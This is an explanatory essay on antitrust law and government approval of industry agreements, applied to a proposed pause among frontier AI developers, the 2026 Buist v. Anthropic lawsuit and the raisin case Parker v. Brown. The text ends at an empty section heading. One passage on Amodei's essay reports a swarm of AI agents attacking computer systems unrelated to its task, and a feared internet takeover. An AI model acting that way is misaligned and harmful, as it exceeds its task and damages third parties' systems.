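# Antitrust immunity for industry agreements approved or extended by government, and its use for AI safety cooperation

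## What cartel law forbids and what government approval can change

Competition law (antitrust law, in American usage) forbids rival companies to agree on prices or on how much each will produce. Companies that do so form a cartel, and in the United States their managers can go to prison for it. Governments have nevertheless approved many such agreements, and have sometimes made them binding on companies that never signed. California did so for raisin growers, in the programme at issue in Parker v. Brown (US Supreme Court, 1943), and the Netherlands for pension funds, in the scheme at issue in Albany (European Court of Justice, 1999).

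This question now arises in artificial intelligence. Suppose five frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, agree on a safety rule, such as a coordinated pause in which all of them delay training or release once a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. If a government then makes the rule binding on every developer in the market, is the agreement still a cartel?

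A government can make an industry agreement binding on companies that didn't sign it without exempting the original signatories from antitrust liability. These are separate legal acts, so the signatories may well still be liable.

### The American prohibition

Section 1 of the U.S. *Sherman Act* of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". The offence is the agreement, so two AI developers that promise each other to slow down may break section 1, even though neither would break it by deciding alone to slow down.

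Read literally, the section would outlaw ordinary business contracts, since every contract restrains somebody. Courts therefore apply it only to unreasonable restraints. They condemn certain agreements, such as price fixing, under the per se rule, without hearing any justification. Most American antitrust cases instead fall under the rule of reason, where a court studies the industry and the history of the restraint, and weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. Courts normally apply the per se rule to output restrictions, which are agreements among competitors to produce, develop or release less than they otherwise would, as the lawyer Nicholas Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. They relax the rule where a product could not exist without some agreement among rivals. Sports leagues are the usual example,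 because teams need common rules to play a match.

Cartel law treats a limit on output as harshly as a price agreement because the two have the same effect. In an invented example, five AI companies sell identical monthly subscriptions. Together they can sell Q million subscriptions at a price of P dollars, where P = 130 − Q, and each subscriber costs $10 a month to serve. If each company chooses its own size, each ends up with 20 million subscribers, for a total of 100 million, a price of $30, and a monthly profit of $400 million per company. No company can gain by changing its size alone. Growing to 21 million subscribers would push the price down to $29 and reduce the company's profit to $399 million, and shrinking to 19 million would reduce its profit by the same amount.

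Now the five companies agree, for safety's sake, that none of them will serve more than 12 million people until testing improves. They never mention price, but the agreement leaves only 60 million subscriptions for sale, and the price rises to $70, the level at which 60 million people will buy one. Each company's profit rises to $720 million a month. The remaining subscribers together pay $2.4 billion a month more than before. Another 40 million people go without a service they would have bought at $30, which leaves them worse off by $800 million a month. In total, customers lose $3.2 billion a month, twice the $1.6 billion the companies gain.

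None of these numbers depends on why the companies agreed to the cap. The cap might also prevent an accident that would cost far more than $3.2 billion a month, but a court applying section 1 will not normally consider that benefit.

### Safety as a defence

The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The Society's code of ethics forbade its members to quote prices to clients who were still choosing a firm. When the government sued, the Society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, inferior work on bridges and buildings, which would endanger the public. The trial court made no findings on whether this was true, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that it did not need to.

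According to the Court, the rule of reason concerns only an agreement's effect on competition, so defendants cannot argue that competition itself is dangerous. The justices called the Society's argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". They pointed out that cars, drugs and aircraft parts can also kill people, and that an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the statute. The Court's view was that anyone who believes an industry would do better without competition should take the argument to Congress.

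The ruling leaves some room for safety measures. In a footnote, the Court accepts safety-related limits on how a product is marketed, if they have no anticompetitive effect and reasonably serve the seller's aim of protecting the public. Two justices declined to join the main part of the reasoning, and one of them, Harry Blackmun, wanted more flexibility for professions that regulate themselves. Felstead thinks joint testing and the sharing of incident reports would probably survive a challenge. A pause is harder to defend, but he suggests that one run by an independent auditor, with objective tests, might at least be considered under the rule of reason.

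Even under the rule of reason, the developers could not defend the pause simply by arguing that it makes a catastrophe less likely. They would have to show that the added safety helps competition, perhaps with evidence that customers will not buy AI services at all unless they trust the whole industry's testing.

### Who can sue

The Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce the federal antitrust laws, but only the Department of Justice can prosecute crimes. The maximum penalties in the Sherman Act are a $100 million fine for a corporation, and a $1 million fine and ten years in prison for an individual, though another federal statute allows fines of up to twice the cartel's gain or the victims' loss. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents. Private businesses and individuals can also sue, and they bring most antitrust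 suits, according to the FTC's guide.

Congress gave private plaintiffs strong incentives to sue. *Relationship Between Public and Private Antitrust Enforcement* (2015), a paper the US government submitted to the OECD, describes them. A successful plaintiff collects three times its loss (treble damages) plus attorneys' fees. Many small buyers can join in a class action, and their lawyers often work for a share of the winnings. Each member of a cartel is liable for the damage that all of them caused. In the invented example, subscribers overpay by $2.4 billion a month, so their claim grows by $7.2 billion a month, and a court could make any one of the five companies pay all of it.

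Private plaintiffs can also sue without an agency's permission. Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September 2026 over an alleged agreement to slow development, as Fortune reported in *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). To protect companies in practice, any government approval must therefore stop suits of this kind.

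### The European prohibition

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies, and decisions by their trade associations, that may affect trade between member states and have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its examples include agreements that limit or control production, technical development or investment, and a coordinated pause in AI development fits that description.

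Paragraph 3 lifts the prohibition from an agreement that meets four conditions:

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
3. Every restriction in it is indispensable to that benefit.
4. It does not let the parties eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

Since 2004 companies have had to judge for themselves whether they qualify, and they carry the burden of proof if a regulator or court disagrees. Safety is easier to use as a justification here than under the Sherman Act, at least where the product's buyers get the benefit. The case for an AI pause rests mostly on benefits to everyone else, which fit the second condition less well. An agreement that covered every developer would also have trouble meeting the fourth condition, unless the developers kept competing on price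 and features.

The European Commission can fine a company that breaks EU cartel law up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Injured customers can sue in national courts for their actual loss, but not for triple damages.

### Why the parties want a government at all

Although the cap in the example is so profitable, the five companies still have a use for government, because each would make even more by staying out of the agreement.

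Suppose four companies sign and the fifth does not. With its rivals held at 12 million subscribers each, the fifth earns the most by expanding to 36 million. The price drops from $70 to $46. The outsider earns $1,296 million a month, while each signatory earns $432 million, only slightly more than the $400 million it made with no agreement. If two companies stay out, each signatory earns $336 million, less than it made with no agreement.

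A safety agreement has the same weakness even if nobody in it cares about price. A developer that stays out keeps its release schedule and picks up customers, and the danger remains because one unsafe model may be enough to cause harm. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a safety researcher who had resigned from OpenAI and warned that, however responsible one lab is, "others can still cut corners to catch up". In July 2026, senior staff at several leading labs signed a statement expressing much the same worry about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

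This is why an extension is appealing. It is an act by which government makes a private agreement binding on firms that did not sign it. In the example, an extension would hold the fifth company to 12 million subscribers and put the price back up to $70. But undercutting by outsiders is one of the main reasons cartels break up, so the same government act that would make a safety rule effective would also make a price cartel last.

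### Five things a government can do

Government "approval" can mean at least five different acts, which give very different protection against a private lawsuit.

| What the government does | Example | Does it stop a private plaintiff in the United States? |
|---|---|---|
| Commands the conduct by law | A statute that bans release of any model that fails a set test | Yes: the companies are obeying a law, not an agreement |
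| Authorises private companies to restrain competition | California's raisin programme | Yes, if a state does it and meets two conditions |
| Extends an agreement to non-signatories | Dutch pension funds | Not by itself |
| Exempts a class of agreements by statute | Farm cooperatives | Yes, within the terms of the statute |
| Promises, through an enforcement agency, not to sue | A Department of Justice business review letter | No |

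A government command is the safest of these for the companies. Felstead sees no antitrust violation where developers pause because a law or regulation requires it, but considerable risk where they pause under a contract with one another. However, officials must make the decision themselves. A statute that obliges everyone to follow whatever the leading companies agree on is a command in form only, and a court would examine who actually set the limit.

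Under the American rule of state-action immunity, federal antitrust law does not apply to restraints imposed by a state, or to private conduct that a state has authorised and supervised. Private conduct must meet two conditions to qualify. State policy must be clearly intended to displace competition (clear articulation), and state officials must actually review the private decisions and be able to reject or change them (active supervision). The immunity belongs to the states, so a federal agency that wants to authorise a restraint needs a statute from Congress. In the Socony-Vacuum case of 1940, oil companies relied on the approval of federal officials as a defence, but the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge of a price-raising scheme, and their acquiescence in it, gave no immunity.

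When a government extends an agreement, firms that did not sign it must also comply. Extension does not settle whether the original agreement was lawful, so the signatories need another rule to protect them from cartel law. In Albany, that rule was an exemption that the European Court of Justice created for collective agreements between employers and workers.

A statutory exemption binds every plaintiff, public or private, because it changes the law that the court applies. Congress has passed several, and the Supreme Court listed some of them in the engineers' case, including those for farm cooperatives, insurance and joint operating agreements between newspapers. Some exemptions are only partial. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that joint research ventures are judged under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the actual loss for ventures that notify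 the government. Felstead concludes that a development pause may fall outside the Act, because it excludes output restrictions. In 2015, Congress passed an outright exemption for companies that exchange information about cybersecurity threats, but it covers only information and assistance, so it does not cover a pause.

A promise from the enforcer is the easiest protection to get and the weakest. Companies can describe a plan to the Antitrust Division and ask for a business review letter. The letter can only state the Department of Justice's enforcement intentions, because the Department has no authority to give private parties advisory opinions, according to its *Antitrust Division business review procedure* (2010). The letter does not bind courts or private litigants, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). It does not bind the states either. When the Division closed its investigation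 of a 2007 merger between school bus companies, eleven states sued anyway, according to the OECD paper. General guidance is no more dependable. The two federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024 and only began collecting comments on new ones in February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comments on Business Collaboration Guidance* (2026).

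Most antitrust experts nonetheless seem to prefer guidance. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of them whether agreements to slow AI down need special protection. Most opposed an exemption, and the most common answer was that agency guidance would usefully supplement existing law. One member doubted that the engineers' case lets an agency or a court weigh safety against competition at all. The majority view is reasonable for joint testing, which is probably lawful already, but guidance on a coordinated pause would leave the developers exposed to the plaintiffs most likely to sue.

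### What to ask of each case

Labels such as "approved" or "supervised" are not very informative, so it helps to ask the same questions about every scheme. Did officials choose the restraint, or did the companies choose it and officials sign it? Who reviewed it afterwards, and did they ever refuse anything? What did it restrain? A rule about testing leaves companies free to compete on price, while a cap on subscribers does not. Did it bind only the companies that signed, or their rivals as well? What happened to price and output once it was in force?

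## The 2026 lawsuit over slowing AI development

In Buist v. Anthropic, four subscribers to AI services accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to improve their models more slowly. No government had ordered, approved or extended the alleged agreement, so the companies have no immunity from the ordinary rules of the Sherman Act. The case is therefore a baseline for judging what government approval would add.

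### How the dispute began

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had raised the idea of a joint pause by June 2026. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) recounts an essay by the company's Anthropic Institute on AI systems that could design their own successors. The institute wrote that Anthropic would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. Huamani reports that in July, the senior staff who described the pressure not to slow down alone also called on the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

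Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more specific proposal on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His reasons were that AI was speeding up the development of better AI, and that a swarm of AI agents had recently attacked computer systems unrelated to its task, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

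Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. He called some forms of coordination in the second step "legally challenging". According to Huamani, Amodei wanted the government to mediate talks between the labs "or at least enable" them, by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

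His rivals answered the same day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to bring in independent evaluators too, in a reply reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed the idea too, but Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had spoken against it two days before the essay, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026).

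On 14 September, Altman said that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements, but did "not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" before starting work. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The subscribers sued on 18 September in the federal court for the Northern District of California.

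### What the plaintiffs claim

The plaintiffs live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and are asking for treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial. The court had not certified a class as of 3 October, according to Levine's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (2026).

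The plaintiffs argue that slower improvement is a kind of output restriction. In the invented example of the five AI companies, a cap on subscribers raised the price of an unchanged service. Here the price stays the same, but subscribers allegedly get a worse service than they would have under competition.

This is unusual, but enforcers have treated agreements to hold back technology as cartels before. In 1969 the Department of Justice sued the big American carmakers, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing equipment to reduce pollution. The carmakers settled, so no court ruled on the theory. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Both cases involved technology that protects the public. The AI companies can say that they want to slow down a technology that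 could endanger the public, although section 1 does not obviously make that distinction.

The plaintiffs' complaint is that rival companies allegedly decided together to slow down, without the backing of any public authority. They do not object to a company deciding this on its own, and they do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, according to Stan. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, even said that AI "could kill us all" if profit-seeking companies control safety through private agreements.

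The plaintiffs rely entirely on executives' public statements and press reports, with no internal documents, minutes or confidential witnesses. They present this as a strength, describing an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also point out that the waiver Amodei wanted does not exist, that Congress has enacted no exemption, and that no agency compelled the companies to act. Compulsion would have been a good defence, and the idea is not far-fetched. By Parekh's account, in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days.

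Damages will be difficult to prove even if the plaintiffs are right about everything else. In a price-fixing case, an economist can compare the price during the cartel with the price before it. Here they would have to estimate how good Claude or Gemini would have been without the agreement, and what the difference was worth to a subscriber. The plaintiffs also sued only six days after the essay, when subscribers could hardly have lost much. An injunction is easier to get in this respect, because a plaintiff only has to show a threat of future loss.

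### Was there an agreement?

The companies' most natural defence is that four executives expressed similar opinions but made no agreement. The leading case is *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), in which telephone customers claimed that the regional phone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. The customers' main evidence was that the companies had stayed out. They also cited a chief executive's public statement that entering a neighbour's territory might make money but wouldn't be right.

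The Supreme Court dismissed the suit. Companies may act alike for their own separate reasons, so a complaint about parallel conduct must include facts that plausibly suggest an agreement. If it doesn't, the case ends before the plaintiffs can demand internal documents. This early test matters a great deal to the Buist plaintiffs because they need such documents.

The plaintiffs can point to more evidence of an agreement than the telephone customers could. Amodei explicitly proposed coordination, and the plaintiffs treat his essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) supports this approach. A Texas cinema operator sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients, and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. The distributors largely complied. The Supreme Court inferred an agreement among them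 without direct evidence that they had spoken to each other, because each knew that the others had the same proposal and that the plan needed all of them to take part.

The AI executives also knew that their rivals had read the same proposal. The July statement helps the plaintiffs because, if any lab that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, several labs slowing down at once would look like the result of an agreement.

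But the film distributors changed their contracts, and an executive can praise an essay without changing anything. The clearest promise in Altman's first reply was about admitting evaluators, which doesn't restrict anyone's output. Lehane's confirmation helps the plaintiffs most because it concerns actual contact between competitors, but the three companies may have been discussing test methods or security. Meetings alone are weak evidence. In a 2015 case about guitar prices, the federal appeals court that covers California held that taking part in trade association meetings does not suggest an illegal agreement.

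The claim against OpenAI, Anthropic and Google seems to have a reasonable chance of passing the *Twombly* test. The claim against SpaceXAI looks weaker because Lehane did not name it as a participant in the talks.

The companies' next steps will also count as evidence. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced steps that Anthropic was taking on its own. The company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). The delay will support Anthropic's claim that it acted independently if its rivals keep to their old schedules, but if they announce similar delays, the plaintiffs will probably argue that the companies are carrying out the agreement.

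### Would the agreement be illegal per se?

Suppose the plaintiffs do prove an agreement. If the court applies the per se rule, the companies lose without any hearing on safety.

Felstead, who wrote his analysis before the lawsuit, thinks the risk depends on how developers design a pause. He starts from a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Frontier models undergo tests for dangerous capabilities, and when one fails, its developer stops work on it. Other developers receive a notice and pause work on similar models. Everyone resumes once the developers have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. The scheme has several versions:

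| Version | What the developers commit to | Antitrust risk, in Felstead's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Nothing. Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses | Moderate. It is more defensible than a direct pact, but one company's failed test still holds back another's product |
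| Formal agreement | All promise each other to pause under stated conditions | High. A court may condemn it per se as an output restriction |

A pause needs commitments, notices, verification and penalties to work, and all of these help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. A looser understanding, such as the one alleged in Buist, is harder to prove but less likely to slow AI development.

The best argument against the per se rule is that courts have very little experience with agreements to slow a product's improvement for safety reasons. In *Leegin* (2007), a case about minimum retail prices, the Supreme Court said that the rule is appropriate only after courts have had considerable experience with a type of restraint. A judge might therefore want to hear evidence before condemning such an agreement. The plaintiffs would answer that courts already know limits on output well, and that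 using them in a new industry does not make them a new type of restraint.

The companies could also present a pause as part of a larger, lawful project. American courts apply the rule of reason to a restraint that is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint venture. If developers run a joint testing programme, they could argue that the tests are pointless unless a failure has consequences. This argument is fairly convincing for pausing the model that failed, but less so for pausing other developers' models, because keeping those on schedule would not make the test any less accurate.

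Winning this argument would not be enough to win the case. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), which Felstead quotes, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to college football, as courts do for sports leagues. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) still lost because it had capped the number of football games on television and could not justify the cap.

### Can the companies argue safety?

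Under the rule of reason, the companies would face an obstacle in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), in which the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself is dangerous. The decision remains good law, and a unanimous Court cited it in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), a case about limits on benefits for college athletes, when rejecting the idea that a restraint deserves special treatment because it serves an important social goal.

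Felstead sees some room for a different result, because the risks from frontier AI are catastrophic and widely spread, and fall mostly on people who are not the companies' customers. He thinks a court might be more charitable towards a monitored pause triggered by a failed test. The companies could also cite *United States v. Brown University* (1993), a case about an agreement between elite universities on financial aid. A federal appeals court ordered the trial judge to look more closely at the universities' social justifications, including better access for poorer students. But the universities were non-profits, the decision does not bind a court in California, and it came long before *Alston*.

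A more promising argument is that safety is part of the product's quality. Business customers plausibly prefer a model that does not attack other people's computers, and they might accept slower progress in return. The plaintiffs could reply that a developer who believes this can delay its own model and advertise the delay. The companies would then need to explain why competition cannot provide the safety customers want, perhaps because customers cannot tell a safe model from an unsafe one.

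Letting courts weigh safety against competition also carries risks. One expert who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's question on AI cooperation warned that once judges and agencies accept one goal unrelated to competition, they will have to consider many others. Another noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

### Asking for an exemption

Amodei's request for a waiver was lawful, however the rest of the case is decided. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, people do not violate antitrust law by genuinely trying to persuade the government, even if they are competitors acting together and want a law that would hurt their rivals.

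The doctrine takes its name from two Supreme Court cases. In *Noerr* (1961), railroads had run a publicity campaign to get laws passed against long-distance trucking. The Court held that the Sherman Act regulates business, not politics, and that officials need to be able to hear what people want. In *Pennington* (1965), a miners' union and large coal companies had allegedly lobbied the Secretary of Labor for a minimum wage that would hurt smaller mines. The Court applied the same principle to requests made to executive officials.

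The protection for requests to government does not cover a private restraint that accompanies the request. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C. refused to take new cases until the city raised their fees. The city gave in. The Supreme Court still held the boycott illegal per se because the lawyers had restrained trade themselves to get the law they wanted, whereas in *Noerr* any restraint would have come from the legislature.

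So AI developers may jointly ask Congress to limit the pace of AI development, but they are not allowed to agree to follow such a limit before Congress enacts it, even to show that it works. Huamani reports that the Buist plaintiffs do not object to the companies seeking regulation or an antitrust exemption.

They do, however, use the waiver request as evidence, arguing that Amodei's question about legality shows that the companies understood their conduct as coordination, and that Altman's decision not to wait shows intent. This is probably permissible, because a footnote in *Pennington* allows a trial judge to admit evidence of lobbying if it helps to explain the purpose of other conduct. But the evidence isn't very strong, since a cautious executive asks whether a plan is legal before carrying it out, and the work Altman wanted to begin may have been only safety testing. If judges read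 too much into such requests, companies would have a reason to stop making them.

### Reactions to the waiver request

The developers want legal protection mainly because slowing down alone is expensive. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that coordination would give them time for safety research "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The phrase could be awkward in court, since cartel members also want to cut back without losing customers to each other. Felstead adds that even an agreement that would eventually survive in court could expose a developer to years of litigation and the risk of treble damages, so its lawyers may advise against signing without legal protection.

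It is less clear how much protection the companies want. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for conversations, which would not cover a resulting agreement on pace. But according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Senators had already tried to add an AI exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

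The Trump administration's term "moat-digging" means that the companies want to keep new competitors out. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had made a similar point on 15 September, speaking for himself and without naming Anthropic. He said that companies asking for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time set off "all of my alarm bells" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He reasoned that regulation would protect the incumbents from newcomers, while the exemption would let them stop competing with each other.

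President Trump himself objected for nearly the opposite reason, asking why industry leaders would want regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, said there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from the antitrust laws, because they could collude and stifle competition.

Critics outside government were also suspicious. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse, though they propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell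 shares to the public.

These critics are right about the incentives, but we can't infer from them whether the danger is real, and a company could be motivated by both self-interest and concern about safety. Their criticism is a good reason to limit any exemption to specific safety measures and to have someone other than the companies decide when those measures apply. Felstead also rejects a general exemption and wants conditions that prevent companies from using a safety mechanism as cover for ordinary collusion.

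Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, doubts that the companies need a waiver for most of what they want to do. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, he argues that several existing legal routes, which offer different degrees of protection, leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. His argument is plausible for everything short of an agreement on the pace of AI development.

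Felstead considers the cleanest solution for a pause to be a law requiring developers to stop when a model crosses a set threshold, though in June he thought Congress was unlikely to pass one soon. Amodei has since moved toward this approach, and his November essay proposes legislation that would include a speed limit on using AI to improve AI. According to Parekh, the proposed legal wait is 60 to 90 days.

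*Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that state governments, as well as Congress, can let AI companies coordinate on safety without breaking federal antitrust law.

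## California raisins: Parker v. Brown

State-action immunity, the rule that would allow this, comes from *Parker v. Brown* (1943), in which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a California programme that kept most of the state's raisin crop off the open market. The justices assumed that the programme would have violated the Sherman Act if growers had set it up by private contract.

### Why the growers wanted the state's help

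The price of raisins peaked at $235 a ton in 1921. Growers planted more vines, and the price collapsed. In most years after that, raisins sold for $40 to $60 a ton, although one University of California study estimated that producing a ton cost about $72 on a farm with the usual yield. At the end of each season, 30% to 50% of the crop was still unsold.

Farmers had tried to limit sales through voluntary cooperatives, but independent growers undercut them, as Gillman, Graber and Whittington explain in *American Constitutionalism* (2013). California's lemon growers had a similar problem, according to the Supreme Court of California's *Agricultural Prorate Com. v. Superior Ct* (1936). In 1935 they told the state that a voluntary programme had restricted only part of the lemon crop. They asked it to extend the restrictions to all growers, arguing that "the burden of this surplus control should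 be spread over all producers".

### How the Prorate Act worked

The California Agricultural Prorate Act of 1933 gave farmers a way to get one. By 1940, after several amendments, the procedure was as follows:

1. Ten growers in a proposed zone petitioned a state commission for a marketing programme. The commission consisted of the state's Director of Agriculture and eight members whom the governor appointed and the state senate confirmed.
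2. The commission held a public hearing. To grant the petition, it had to find that a programme would prevent "agricultural waste" without allowing growers unreasonable profits.
3. Growers nominated candidates for a programme committee. The Director chose the members from this list, with the commission's approval, and could add up to two packers (the companies that clean and ship the crop) or other handlers.
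4. The committee wrote the programme. After a second public hearing, the commission could approve it or change it first.
5. The growers had to consent. The programme needed the support of 65% of the growers in the zone, owning 51% of the acreage.
6. The Director then had to put the programme into force for everyone in the zone, including growers who had opposed it.

The legislature used "waste" to mean harvesting and delivering more of a crop than the market demanded, so a programme could prevent waste by withholding edible food from buyers.

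Growers who sold outside the programme, and packers who bought from them, committed a crime and could go to jail. They also owed the state $500 for each violation.

### The 1940 raisin programme

Raisin Proration Zone No. 1 covered eight counties, which grew almost all the raisins eaten in the United States and nearly half of the world's crop. Between 90% and 95% of California's raisins left the state.

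From September 1940, every grower in the zone who wanted to market raisins had to deliver them to the committee's receiving stations. At least 20% of the crop went into a surplus pool, which the committee could sell only for by-products and other uses outside the normal raisin trade. Another 50% went into a stabilisation pool, which the committee sold gradually and never below the market price. Growers could sell the other 30% themselves, after paying a fee of $2.50 a ton. When the programme took effect, the price to growers rose immediately from $45 a ton to $55 or more.

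Growers did not have to wait for the committee to sell the pooled raisins, because they received an advance on each ton. A grower with 100 tons of Thompson Seedless raisins, all of standard quality, would have received:

| Where the raisins went | Tons | Payment per ton | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free sale | 30 | $55, less the $2.50 fee | $1,575 |
| Stabilisation pool | 50 | $55 advance | $2,750 |
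| Surplus pool | 20 | $27.50 advance | $550 |
| All raisins | 100 | | $4,875 |

Without the programme, he would have received $4,500 for the whole crop at $45 a ton, assuming he could sell it all. The programme therefore left him $375 better off, and he would also get a share of any further profit from the pools. The committee's opening price for Thompson Seedless raisins in the stabilisation pool was $60 a ton, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Brown v. Parker* (1941).

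But if this grower had ignored the programme while everyone else obeyed it, he would have sold all 100 tons at $55 and made $5,500. That is $625 more than he got by complying, which is why the programme needed penalties. Two fines of $500 would have exceeded the gain.

The programme also relied on federal money. The Commodity Credit Corporation, a federal agency, lent the zone more than $5 million against 109,000 tons of pooled raisins, and another agency eventually took 33,000 of those tons for poor relief and wartime aid to allies. So California's restrictions probably weren't the only cause of the price rise from $45 to $55.

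### Brown's lawsuit

Porter Brown grew and packed raisins. The programme let him sell freely only 60 of the 200 tons he grew in 1940, but his larger problem was finding raisins to pack. He had expected to sell 3,000 tons that season at $60 a ton, and had signed contracts for 762½ tons before the programme began. Now he could buy only raisins that came with a certificate, or pooled raisins on the committee's terms. California demanded $13,000 in penalties from him, and he sued the responsible officials to stop them from enforcing the programme.

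Brown at first relied on the Commerce Clause of the Constitution and did not mention antitrust law. The clause gives Congress the power to regulate trade among the states, and courts have long read it as also limiting what states can do to that trade when Congress has not acted.

In July 1941 a panel of three federal judges ruled for Brown by two votes to one and ordered the state not to enforce the programme against him. The majority called the programme a "controlled embargo" on California's raisins, meant to control their price. They reasoned that if California could do this to its fruit, every state could do it to every industry within its borders.

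Judge Leon Yankwich dissented, arguing that the programme regulated sales between growers and packers inside California, before the raisins entered interstate trade. He feared that his colleagues' reasoning would threaten laws on wages, working hours and factory safety, which also raise costs and reduce the quantity of goods available to other states.

### The Sherman Act question

The Supreme Court raised the antitrust issue itself. According to *Cantor v. Detroit Edison* (1976), the Court had just held in another case that a state is a "person" entitled to sue for treble damages under the Sherman Act. This raised the question of whether a state could also violate the Act. The Court ordered a second argument in Brown's case and asked the federal government, which was not a party, for its views as a friend of the court.

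The government's lawyers supported Brown. They accepted that Congress had left states free to regulate business in many ways, such as by setting electricity rates, but argued that a state could not eliminate competition in an industry that served the whole country. In their view, a state statute must give way when it obstructs a federal one. They did not accuse California's officials of breaking the law.

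This was awkward for the federal government, because officials in its own Department of Agriculture had helped draft the raisin programme, and the federal loans had been conditional on California adopting it.

The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for California. Chief Justice Harlan Stone assumed that Congress could forbid programmes like this one, so the only question was whether the Sherman Act did. He found no sign that it did, since the statute does not mention restraints imposed by states, and its sponsor, Senator John Sherman, had told Congress that it prevented only "business combinations". Stone added that in a federal system, when Congress has not said that it is taking away a state's control over its own officials, courts should not lightly assume that it meant to.

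The remaining objection was that the growers had proposed the programme and voted for it. Stone answered that it had no force until the state adopted it, and that the state enforced it with criminal penalties. In his view, the vote was a condition the legislature had attached to its own regulation, so it did not make the programme an agreement among growers.

Stone also wrote that a state cannot give people immunity simply by authorising them to violate the Sherman Act or by declaring their conduct lawful. He cited the *Northern Securities* case of 1904, in which a railroad holding company could not defend itself by pointing to the New Jersey law under which it had been formed. He left open what would happen if a state itself joined a private agreement.

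The ruling also ended Brown's resistance in the state courts. In February 1943 the California Court of Appeal reversed a judgment in a separate case between him and the zone, *Raisin Proration Zone No. 1 v. Brown* (1943), citing only the Supreme Court's decision.

### The effect on other states

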